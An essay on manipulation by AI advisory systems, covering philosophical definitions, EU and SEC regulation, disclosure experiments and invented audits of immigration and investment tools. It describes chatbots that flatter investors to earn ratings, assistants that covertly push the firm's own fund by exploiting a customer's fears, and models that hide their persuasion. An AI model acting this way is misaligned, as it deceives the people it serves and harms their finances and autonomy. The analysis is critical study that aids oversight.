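A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to check is to draw a diagram with arrows for cause and effect. If a path leads from the system's actions to its reward through a person's beliefs or feelings, the system has an incentive to change them. For the flattering chatbot, the path runs from its reply to the investor's mood, then to her rating, then to the reward. This does not prove that the chatbot flatters people, because flattery may never have come up in training. A system may also influence people by chance, without any incentive.

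Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a sense that does not imply a mind. A system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning to achieve an objective. One sign would be changing its methods to preserve its influence. If the investor began to distrust compliments, for example, the chatbot might start quoting favourable analysts instead. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure intent. But they worry that a definition without it would be too broad, because it would include a system that manipulated someone once while trying out actions at random.

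Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, which puts them closer to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum than to Noggle or Klenk. But they define coercion differently, as influence that people are aware of but do not agree to. By that definition, an unwelcome but harmless advertisement would be coercive, which is hard to accept.

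Judging harm requires asking whether the person would have been better off without the influence. For the investor, that means guessing what she would have done without consulting the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues note that some apparent manipulation is not clearly harmful, and that people will disagree about which changes in someone's beliefs or preferences count as harm.

### Who intends a tactic that the model finds

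Carroll and colleagues contrast Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view with that of the philosopher Marcia Baron. Baron holds that manipulators need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how they do it; they need not intend to manipulate. Klenk's injustice-based account requires no intention at all.

In *The Autonomous Choice Architect*, Stuart Mills and Henrik Skaug Sætra (2022) argue that software that selects whichever design is most likely to achieve a set objective can do the work of a human choice architect, but that people remain responsible for the influence. This suggests that a defender of the hidden-influence account can simply attribute the intention to whoever operates the software.

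The defence clearly works if the operator tells the model to conceal its aim, as Werner and colleagues did. It also works if the operator sets a secret aim and leaves the tactics to the model. A sales manager who tells staff to push a certain fund and not mention their bonuses intends customers to misunderstand the purpose of the advice, even if each salesperson invents their own pitch.

It is less convincing if the operator sets a target but does not ask for secrecy. Suppose a firm has software that adjusts its chat assistant every week to increase deposits. After some months, the assistant tells customers that each suggestion is "purely about your goals", because customers who see this phrase deposit more. Nobody at the firm wrote the phrase or knows about it. No person intends the concealment unless managers later discover the phrase and keep it because it brings in money.

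This gives the firm a reason not to read the conversations. Managers cannot intend what they do not know about, so the firm could avoid the charge of manipulation by staying ignorant. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's idea of a manipulative practice helps a little, because it depends on what a reasonable person should expect. Given the experiments by Sabour, Akbulut and their colleagues, a firm that gives a chatbot a sales target should expect it to influence customers in ways they do not notice. But on the Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum account, this influence is manipulation only if somebody intends to hide it. Baron's standard deals with the problem more directly, since a firm that avoids finding out how its assistant meets the target is reckless.

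Another answer is that the model itself has the necessary intention. Salvi and colleagues' models disparaged rival books less when instructed to hide their persuasion, which looks like planning in Carroll and colleagues' thin sense. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require intention because people do not expect deliberate interference with their decisions. Software that plans a hidden influence violates this expectation as much as a person would.

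The thin sense of intent arguably covers too much. A program that keeps rearranging a shop's home page to maintain sales also adapts to preserve its influence, yet few people would say that it intends to hide anything. Adaptation alone should therefore not be enough. There should also be evidence that the system's behaviour depends on whether people notice its tactics, for example that it drops one once users start to comment on it. With such evidence, it is reasonable to say that a model manipulated someone even if no person planned it. The operator would still be accountable, since Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems that behave unpredictably.

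### An assistant that recommends the firm's own fund

Suppose a customer asks a trading app's chat assistant where to invest £5,000 for her retirement. The firm has told the assistant to favour the firm's own fund, which charges higher fees than a nearly identical rival, and not to mention this. Over several messages, she reveals that she fears she has started too late. The assistant replies that the firm's fund is popular with people who are catching up.

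She could reasonably assume that the advice was meant to serve her, and the DeepMind participants' ratings suggest that many people would. The firm deliberately hid the purpose of the advice, and the assistant used her fear and tailored its reply to her. This is manipulation under both of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definitions, and would be even if the fund did well.

A line at the bottom of the screen stating that the firm "may earn fees from some products" would not change much, because she still would not know that the fees had shaped this recommendation. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that chat agents should have fiduciary duties, as some human advisers do. They would have to act in good faith and disclose any conflict of interest, and could decline to answer if the conflict was serious enough. In this case, the assistant could state next to its recommendation that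 the firm earns more from its own fund and that a cheaper one is available. It would also have to describe the cheaper fund fairly. If it gave the firm's fund three enthusiastic paragraphs and the cheaper fund a single flat sentence, she would know about the conflict but could still mistake the comparison for a balanced one.

By contrast, the chatbot's praise for the investor's plan to put half her savings into one company is not manipulation on the hidden-influence account if the developer did not know that training had made the chatbot flatter people, and nothing suggests that the chatbot adjusts its flattery to avoid notice. The developer was still careless if it offered the chatbot for financial advice without checking whether it would tell customers when their plans were bad. If the developer then found out about the flattery and kept it because praised customers come back more often,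 it would be manipulating them.

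## Two attempts to put the distinction into law

An assistant that secretly favours its owner's fund manipulates the customer, but the firm has not necessarily broken the law. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's decisions and so cause significant harm. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, proposed a rule on conflicts of interest that did not depend on showing manipulation, but it withdrew the proposal two years later.

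### What the EU bans

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that later changes added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and unintended effects. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out how the Commission interprets the ban. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, notes that they are not binding, so a court could disagree. No authority appears to have published a decision applying Article 5(1)(a) yet.

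Every element in the left-hand column must be present for the ban to apply:

| The EU ban | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account |
|---|---|
| An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Someone uses a hidden influence, with or without software |
| The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially | Someone must intend the influence to be hidden |
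| The technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | The influence must play some part in the decision |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | The decision need not change |
| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | No harm is necessary beyond the loss of autonomy |

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so heavy, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly.

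### Techniques and intentions

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, for example through an image shown too briefly to notice. The European Commission also lists "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. Most uses of either kind of technique would be wrong under the hidden-influence account.

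The category of purposefully manipulative techniques is wider. The Commission describes manipulation as covert "in most cases", and the Act's preamble extends the ban to influences that people notice but cannot resist. A chatbot that openly exploited a recovering alcoholic's craving could therefore fall into this category, though this would not be manipulation on Susser and colleagues' account.

The Commission also considers consent. It gives the example of an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language, which it does not consider manipulative if users are told about the techniques and freely agree to them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could agree, since the learners know what the app is doing even if they cannot perceive each stimulus.

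Despite the word "purposefully", the European Commission does not think anyone has to intend the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it says a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn approval from the people who rate its replies. The ban could therefore cover the chatbot that learned to flatter investors. The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the developer has taken appropriate precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

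This largely removes the advantage of staying ignorant. A firm whose assistant learned to tell customers that its suggestions were "purely about your goals" could not escape the ban just by never reading the conversations. But the Commission's interpretation is a somewhat strained reading of the Act. A company facing a large fine would probably argue that it cannot have done something purposefully if it didn't intend to, and a court might agree.

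### A changed decision and a significant harm

The ban does not seem to protect an investor who would have bought the same fund without the app's hidden influence, because that investor's decision has not changed. In practice, the requirement of a changed decision is less strict than it looks. The European Commission says that authorities need not show that the effect has fully occurred, only that the technique is likely to have it or capable of having it. They should normally consider an average member of the group that the system affects, but can consider a particular person if the system tailors its influence to that person. An experiment like the one with sponsored books would be useful evidence of the effect.

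The requirement of significant harm excludes much more from the ban. In an example that resembles the second martini story, the Commission imagines a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It concludes that the ban does not apply, because the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort.

The Act does not necessarily conflict with the philosophers' view on whether that chatbot manipulates people. Zard (2024), in *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising*, defines manipulation and leaves its harms to a separate study. The Act combines the definition with the harms because its purpose is to prohibit certain practices. Complying with the ban therefore does not show that a firm's system is free of manipulation.

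It is unclear how much harm counts as significant, and Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion ambiguous. The European Commission recommends considering how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm is, and how vulnerable the people affected are. It counts financial harm as well as physical and psychological harm.

Suppose the assistant that promotes its owner's fund operates in the EU, and each customer who follows its advice invests €5,000. If the fund charges 0.6 percentage points more than its rival, each customer loses about €30 in the first year, and a million customers together lose €30 million. The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but also that the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". On that reading, the ban would probably not apply, even though the firm had manipulated a million people.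 The extra fees would add up, so the answer might change for someone who stayed in the fund for thirty years.

The firm could still be breaking other laws. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if they don't cause significant harm. The EU also has conduct rules for investment firms.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act could add to these protections. The Commission has been preparing it to address manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a legislative proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act does not yet bind anyone. As a consumer law, it would do little for someone whose application an officer refuses.

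### When an officer is steered and someone else is harmed

The AI Act's ban extends beyond consumers and covers significant harm to the person whose behaviour the system distorts or to "another person". It can therefore apply when a system manipulates an officer and an applicant suffers as a result. Susser and colleagues' account leaves out this harm to the applicant.

The Home Office and ICE use their tools outside the EU, but an EU country's asylum agency could use AI to produce the three prompts described earlier. The box that openly pressed officers not to override the software would probably be lawful under Article 5(1)(a), because officers would understand its purpose and could resist it. The false "Quality check" would be deceptive. The one-sided document is a harder case because everything in it is true. But the European Commission notes that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised,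 in consumer law, that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The same reasoning could apply to an agency that showed officers only the documents supporting refusal.

An authority would still have to show that the prompt was likely to change officers' decisions and cause significant harm. Sending someone back to a country where the police want to arrest them would clearly be harmful enough. The Commission's main types of harm do not explicitly include loss of liberty, but several weeks in detention would often cause psychological or financial harm.

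Other limits could matter more in practice. The Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a European copy of IPIC, which matches cases to such rules without machine learning, might fall outside the ban however it influenced officers. Member states also decide whether and how far authorities can fine public bodies. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, but a refused applicant may not know that the agency used a tool.

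### Automation bias and the delayed duties

Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias in high-risk systems, which include many that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. This requirement applies whether or not the developer intended to manipulate anyone.

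Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. An officer may know about it and still accept a suggestion because twenty more files are waiting. Article 14 also does not expressly require that rejecting a suggestion be as easy as accepting it. A reason menu like IPIC's would probably be compatible with the article because officers can still override the software.

The Act exempts from these duties some systems that perform only a preparatory task and pose no significant risk, and a developer could argue that a tool for summarising interviews qualifies. There is good reason to reject that argument, because a summary that omits why someone fled can affect the whole decision.

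The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as asylum and visa decisions. General investment advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 gives the customer of a trading app no comparable protection.

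### The SEC's proposal

The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have applied to brokers and investment advisers. It covered any technology that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", including features that nudge or prompt investors as well as those that give explicit advice. It excluded pages that only showed customers their balance and past performance, and chatbots that reset passwords.

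A firm would have had to take three steps:

- identify any conflict of interest in its use of the technology with investors
- determine whether the conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investors'
- if so, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect

An example shows the difference between eliminating a conflict and neutralising it. Suppose an automated adviser scores each fund out of ten for low cost, then adds two points if the firm runs the fund. The firm's fund scores 6 for cost and a rival scores 7, so the firm's fund wins by 8 to 7. Removing the bonus would eliminate the conflict, and the rival would win.

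The firm could instead keep the bonus and give cost more weight. Doubling the cost points would produce a tie at 14, while tripling them would put the rival ahead by 21 to 20. But if the firm's fund had 6.5 points for cost, the bonus would still keep it ahead after tripling, by 21.5 to 21. A weighting that offsets the bonus for one pair of funds may therefore fail for another. The SEC suggested that firms could use A/B tests to check whether their own interests were still determining the results. It also warned that replacing the bonus with a proxy would not count.

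In one of the SEC's examples, an algorithm uses current costs for a firm's own funds but outdated, higher costs for identical funds from competitors. The firm would have had to correct the resulting bias even if nobody had intended it. The rule would also have covered conflicts that a firm "reasonably should have" identified, so managers could not have avoided it by not examining their software.

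### Why disclosure would not have been enough

American securities law often allows firms to deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. The SEC argued that disclosure works badly when software can spread biased advice to many customers faster than the firm can explain the bias. It added that the problem sometimes lies in "human psychological factors, rather than a lack of information", in which case more information may not help.

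The SEC gave the example of its 2022 settlement with the broker Charles Schwab. According to the SEC, Schwab marketed the portfolios of its "no fee" automated adviser as the result of a disciplined method. Schwab had allegedly decided in advance how much of each portfolio to keep in cash, because doing so guaranteed revenue for an affiliated company. Customers could reasonably have assumed that the cash holdings reflected an investment judgment. The SEC's complaint was that Schwab failed to disclose the conflict of interest, but under the 2023 proposal Schwab would also have had to consider whether the cash holdings themselves put its interests ahead of its customers'.

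SEC chair Gary Gensler (2023) defended the proposal as a way to extend established protections to new kinds of interaction with investors. The legal scholar James Tierney (2023) agreed in *The SEC's data analytics rule and the "Netflix problem" in securities regulation*, arguing that existing federal rules for brokers focus on recommendations, while an app can influence trading without clearly making one. Tierney also doubted that competition would protect investors, since they can rarely tell how an opaque system has shaped their choices.

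### The case against the rule

Critics objected to the rule's breadth. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC's New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* called the definition of the technology extraordinarily broad and noted that it went well beyond what most people would consider predictive analytics. The SEC confirmed that a spreadsheet could be covered if it used past market returns to help the firm recommend a mix of investments. Firms could have listed simple spreadsheets together as a single record, but they would still have had to assess them for conflicts, which seems excessive for a tool whose few formulas anyone can read.

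Others thought the rule was unnecessary. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trades Letter to SEC on Predictive Data Analytics Proposal*, a group of trade associations called it "fatally flawed" and asked the SEC to withdraw it. The Financial Services Institute's *Recent Predictive Data Analytics SEC Rule Proposal Could Have Chilling Effect* complained that the SEC treated technology mainly as a danger and overlooked how it had lowered costs, and argued that the proposal overrode existing standards. Robinhood had already argued in 2021, in response to an earlier SEC consultation, that investors can deal with conflicts if firms disclose them adequately.

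The argument that existing law was sufficient is weak for apps on which people trade without advice, because the main federal conduct rule for brokers applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. The argument about cost is stronger. A firm might abandon a useful tool, such as a warning about concentrated investments, if proving that it contained no harmful conflict of interest cost more than the tool was worth. A narrower rule could have focused on systems that adapt to customers or that firms test for their effect on trading.

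Commissioner Mark Uyeda (2023), who refused to support the proposal, also raised a procedural objection. He criticised the idea that a vague reference in a proposal gives the public enough notice of what a final rule may contain.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that any future regulation in these areas would begin with a new proposal. An insurance industry group quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* welcomed the decision, saying that the rule could have discouraged innovation. Cooley's *SEC Abandons Numerous Gensler-Era Proposed Rules* notes that the agency gave no detailed reasons, so the withdrawal is weak evidence for or against the critics' objections.

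### What binds American firms now

American firms still have the duties that the proposal would have added to. Investment advisers are fiduciaries, and the SEC says they must eliminate conflicts of interest or at least disclose them fully and fairly. If an adviser cannot explain a conflict well enough for the client to give informed consent, it must take further steps.

Regulation Best Interest applies to brokers when they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer. They may not put their own interests ahead of the customer's, and must at least disclose their conflicts, reduce those of individual staff, and eliminate time-limited sales contests and quotas for particular securities. Laws against fraud apply whether or not a broker makes a recommendation.

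If an American broker's chat assistant told a customer to buy the firm's own fund, the broker would almost certainly be making a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest. The regulation would be harder to apply to a scheme that gave customers points for every trade, because the broker need not suggest any particular investment. States can impose stricter duties, as Massachusetts did with the rule it tried to enforce against Robinhood, but that rule also depended on whether the broker had given advice.

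### Banning techniques or removing conflicts

The EU's ban requires an authority to examine how a system affects people's decisions. The SEC's proposed rule would have required a firm to examine whose interests its system serves, which is often easier to establish. The Massachusetts settlement did not reveal what Robinhood's staff intended by the messages to new customers, but under the SEC's proposal an examiner could have started from the firm's tests and records. If Robinhood's software had chosen messages because they increased trading, the firm would have had to show that this did not put its revenue ahead of its customers' interests.

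A rule on conflicts can also cover open influence, such as points awarded for trading, so the SEC would not have needed to settle the philosophers' dispute about hidden influence before acting.

Such a rule does not cover manipulation by a firm with nothing to gain, such as one that disguises a protective delay as "Connecting to the market" and loses money whenever a customer cancels. The EU's ban would probably not cover this well-meant manipulation either, since the delay is more likely to prevent harm than to cause it.

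The EU's ban can protect people affected by an officer's decision, an advantage over the SEC's proposal, which covered only investors. But the SEC's method could be adapted. An immigration agency may want to clear a backlog or fill a charter flight, even if it does not profit from a refusal. A regulator could require it to show that these aims did not influence which outcome its software suggested. This requirement would cover even the openly explained box, which the hidden-influence account, and probably Article 5(1)(a), give no reason to forbid.

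## Rules for building and auditing an advisory system

The cases give builders and auditors of advisory systems some idea of what to avoid.

| Case | What the person advised could assume | Was the influence hidden? | Weakness exploited | Targeting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPIC's reason menu | The Home Office wants to find faulty recommendations | No, on the evidence so far | Dislike of extra work | None known | Not manipulation, but wrong to migrants |
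| ICE's tool after June 2017 | The tool could still recommend release | Perhaps, from officers who missed the email | Readiness to follow advice to detain | None known | Probably not manipulation, but it disguised a policy of detention |
| AI asylum summaries | The summary includes the most important facts | Officers may not notice it, but nobody seems to have hidden it | Haste and trust, though not by design | None known | Not manipulation, but careless towards claimants |
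| Points for trading | The firm wants more trades | No | Liking for rewards | None needed | Not manipulation, but wrong if the firm expects customers to lose by it |
| Robinhood's messages to beginners | The tip is there to help | Depends on what the firm intended | Uncertainty about what to buy | New customers | Plausibly manipulation, but unproven |
| Chat assistant that favours the firm's fund | The advice serves the customer | Yes | Fear of having started too late | One customer | Manipulation |

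The chat assistant is the only clear manipulation here, and it is an invented example. A rule that banned only manipulation would leave most of the other cases alone, including those in which people can lose their liberty. The table therefore supports a wider set of constraints:

- The purpose that a screen gives for a prompt should be the real one.
- If the advice changes, the people who use it should learn this on the screen and not only from an email.
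- Accepting advice should take as much effort as rejecting it, unless the extra effort protects the person who bears the result.
- Builders should not choose the content or timing of advice to exploit a user's weaknesses.
- A summary should point to the evidence behind it, and testers should look for omissions as well as errors.

### Susser's proposals and the remedies of 2019

One of Susser's three proposals for software that adapts to its users is to let the "seams" show. Because people stop noticing familiar tools, Susser argues, designers should sometimes give up a smooth experience so that users can see how the system is influencing them. A casework screen could include a line beside each suggested refusal with the rule that produced it. But an officer who sees that line fifty times a day will soon stop noticing it too. Seams probably work best when they appear rarely, for example on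 the day a tool stops recommending release.

Susser also wants firms to be open about using such tools, what outcomes they intend and how the tools bring those outcomes about. Of these, the intended outcome would probably have been the most useful for Robinhood's customers to know.

His last proposal is a strict duty of care requiring builders to create systems that "beyond any doubt advance users' interests". He thinks openness is not enough because builders often profit from working against users, and hidden influence is hard to detect. Large teams also build these systems, so perhaps no single person feels responsible for the effects.

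Taken literally, this standard would rule out nearly all investment advice, because no investment is beyond doubt. It also protects the wrong person in immigration cases, because the user is the officer. Susser relies on Robert Goodin's principle that people have a special responsibility to protect those whose interests are vulnerable to their choices. An asylum claimant is far more vulnerable to the builder's choices than the officer is, so this principle suggests that the builder's duty should extend to the claimant.

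In their shorter 2019 paper, Susser and colleagues recommend collecting less data about people, doubting personalisation as an excuse for collecting it, helping people understand how digital systems influence them, and applying stricter standards in some areas of life than in others. Limits on data would hamper a chat assistant that looks for a customer's fears, but they would not affect IPIC's reason menu, which requires no knowledge of the officer. Investment advice also needs some personal data, such as when a customer plans to retire, so the limit should be on how the data is used. The assistant may use a customer's age to choose which fund to suggest, but it should not tailor its sales pitch to her anxiety.

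Susser and colleagues add that merely telling people they are targets of manipulation does not neutralise it. People would also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. A short notice leaves this out, and few people read a long one carefully enough to benefit. Whether notice works is partly an empirical question, and researchers have run many experiments on it.

### Telling people about a default

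*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that, on average, people went along with nudges slightly more when researchers were open about them. This contradicts the philosopher Luc Bovens's claim that nudges "typically work better in the dark". If he were right, an agency would have a reason to conceal a well-meant default. A 2023 version of the paper, *'Fear of the Light'?*, notes gaps in the evidence: only two of the studies took place in the field, and defaults are over-represented.

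Results from single studies vary more. *Transparency and nudging*, a critical overview of this research, describes an experiment in which the default was to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. Disclosing the default cut the share of people who gave from 62% to 50%. A few experiments found that at least one form of disclosure made people more likely to comply, and most of the others found no significant change. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested a weightier decision, a hypothetical advance directive stating which treatments people would want if they were too ill to say. Participants were told about the default either before or after filling in the form, and could then revise their answers. The default still influenced their choices.

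These results suggest that an honest agency can disclose a default without losing much of its effect, but they give less reason to think that disclosure protects people. Participants may have kept the default because they agreed with its purpose, or because disclosure did not overcome their inertia. Many of these defaults also served charity, research or health, so people had little reason to resist them. They might react differently to a default that earns the firm a commission.

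### Telling people about a conflict of interest

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when an adviser profits from misleading someone. Cain describes the experiment in full in his dissertation. Some of the 147 student participants were estimators, who saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. The others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and then suggest a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed accurately. The others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the researchers told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

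| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimators' earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict of interest. Their suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 without disclosure and by $7.10 with it. Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for this.

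The estimators' results are hard to interpret. Under disclosure, their average estimate almost matched the jars' average value of $18.16, because most people underestimated the coins and the exaggerated advice happened to push them in the right direction. Individual estimates were nevertheless less accurate, because they were more scattered. The fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance.

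To avoid these problems, the researchers ran another experiment with 261 people, using Pittsburgh house sale prices. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict of interest. Sah later repeated the main part of this experiment. Advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure, but it had little or no apparent effect on the people they advised. Disclosure's harm to advisers' honesty is therefore better established than its harm to their clients.

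Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, or because they feel that exaggerating is acceptable once a client has been warned. Software has no conscience, so the second explanation does not apply to it, but it can still compensate for an expected discount. Suppose a firm adjusts its chat assistant every week to meet a sales target, and a new conflict-of-interest label reduces sales. The adjustments may then favour more forceful arguments until sales recover. An auditor should therefore test the assistant again some weeks after the label appears.

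Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers worse, but Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it typically reduced bias among professional financial and medical advisers, whose norms often put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, warn that favourable laboratory results often come from experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A customer who reads a flat description of a cheaper fund has no such clear sign of dishonesty.

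A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice rolls for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers would win a prize only if the person took the worse roll. When advisers recommended the worse roll, 52% of people followed the advice if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable implying that the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank if they chose in private, had time to cool off or learned about the conflict from someone else.

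Rejecting an app's advice insults nobody, so people will probably feel less pressure to accept it than they would with a human adviser. That pressure could return if a human adviser reads the recommendation aloud, or if an officer's manager can see each rejection.

Warnings may be especially weak against anchors, which are suggested figures that sway people's estimates. Cain's dissertation reports an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested figure 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the source wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read a vague warning, like those in brokers' legal documents, that the source may have been trying to influence them. Neither warning significantly reduced the effect of the suggested figure. Because a caution beside a risk score may do very little, an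 agency worried about the score's effect should show it only after the interview.

### Measures against over-reliance

Officers could write down a provisional decision before they see the advice, as the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study did. The main drawback is that reading the transcript and reaching a view first would take up most of the 23 minutes that a summary saved in the Home Office's pilot. Officers might also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice. An agency could limit these problems by requiring a provisional decision only in a random tenth of cases and in every case where a mistake would be hard to undo.

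Equal effort can mean asking officers for a reason whichever way they decide, or not asking at all. Not asking is quicker, but it would deprive the Home Office of information about faulty rules. If officers must always give a reason, some will pick whatever is at the top of the menu. The results in *Bias in the Loop* suggest that equal effort may help, but the settlement with ICE's New York office shows that recording reasons can change little.

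Showing the case against a recommendation resembles getting a second opinion. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took a single piece of conflicted advice almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an unconflicted adviser. This seemed to work only if four conditions held together:

- people knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased
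- they knew that the biased advice came from someone with a conflict
- the biased advice was clearly biased
- they received both pieces of advice at the same time

Software can easily present both sides at once, but making the opposing case independent is harder because one company may have built the system that writes both. The experiment with sponsored books suggested that a system can favour an option by describing its rival blandly. Presenting both sides also gives officers more to read and reduces accuracy somewhat, since a persuasive objection will sometimes lead an officer to reject a sound recommendation.

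### An audit of officers' decisions

Suppose an auditor measures such gains and losses using 1,000 closed immigration cases, so that mistakes can't hurt anyone. Independent experts agree on the right outcome for each case. The auditor plants wrong recommendations in 100 of the cases and randomly assigns officers to two groups, each of which decides all 1,000. One group must give a reason only when rejecting a recommendation, while the other must give a reason for every decision.

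| | Reason only to reject | Reason either way |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 70 | 45 |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 900 | 855 | 810 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 885 | 865 |

The one-sided friction raises the acceptance of wrong recommendations from 45% to 70%, a difference of 25 percentage points. With only 100 planted errors, the true difference could plausibly be from about 12 to 38 points. The range would be wider if a few careless officers handled many of the cases.

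In this example, asking officers for reasons whether they accept or reject a recommendation also makes them reject 45 more of the right recommendations, so they make 20 fewer correct decisions overall. It may still be the better design, because if the wrong recommendations were for detaining people who should be free, preventing 25 wrongful detentions could easily outweigh missing 45 enforcement actions that an officer can reopen later. Auditors should report each kind of error separately and say who bears it.

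Officers in the first group give 75 reasons, one for each recommendation they reject, while officers in the second group give 1,000. At 20 seconds each, the extra 925 reasons take a little over five hours.

### An audit of a default fund

The same method works for investors. Suppose a firm offers its own fund and another that is identical but costs less, so the other is clearly better for the customer. The auditor randomly assigns 1,500 new customers to three equal groups. The firm refunds any extra fees afterwards.

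| Screen | Customers who end up in the firm's fund, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing preselected, so customers must pick a fund | 200 (40%) |
| Firm's fund preselected, without disclosure | 400 (80%) |
| Firm's fund preselected, with disclosure | 360 (72%) |

In the disclosure, the firm states that it preselected its own fund because it earns more from that fund, and that an identical fund costs less. Preselection raises the share of investors who choose the firm's fund by 40 percentage points without the disclosure and by 32 points with it, so disclosure removes only a fifth of the effect.

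The auditor can then tell everyone in the firm's fund what the firm did and let them switch with one click. Suppose 100 of the 400 customers who saw no disclosure switch, but only 9 of the 360 who had already read the disclosure. A quarter of the first group would then have left the fund after learning what the firm had kept from them. This share is a closer measure of the control they lost than the 40 points, although some customers may still stay out of inertia.

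### Steering is not the same as manipulation

In these invented audits, the disclosed default steers customers by 32 points and IPIC-style friction steers officers by 25. On the hidden-influence account, the default is not manipulation, because customers know what the firm is doing and why. The friction would be manipulation if the agency secretly wanted more acceptances, but not if it honestly wanted to find faulty rules or had never thought about the menu. The officers' figure would be 25 in all three cases, so an auditor needs the agency's design records and some evidence of what officers believed about the menu.

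Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, make the general point that a technology's effectiveness does not settle whether it is ethical. Some very effective influences are acceptable, and others do harm even if they fail at what their designers wanted. Susser and Grimaldi think researchers have concentrated on clicks, purchases and time spent on a platform. They suggest other questions, which an auditor could put almost unchanged to officers or investors:

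- Do people know that someone is trying to influence them, and towards what end?
- Do they understand how the technology works?
- Does it seek out their weaknesses?
- How hard is it to resist?
- Do they feel used or exploited when they learn about it afterwards?

An effect can also seem larger or smaller than it is. Susser and Grimaldi cite an experiment in which advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones. Fewer than 1% of viewers bought anything, but the advertisements reached over 3.5 million people, so even a small percentage could mean thousands of sales.

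An audit figure also depends on which screens the auditor compares. Suppose a third group of officers never has to give a reason and accepts 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Compared with that group, requiring a reason only for rejections adds 10 points, and requiring one for either decision removes 15. The original 25 points is the difference between those two screens, and neither is a neutral baseline. The screen without reasons isn't neutral either, because the recommendation still has to appear before or after the evidence. Even if an auditor removed the recommendation, the documents in the file would still come in some order.

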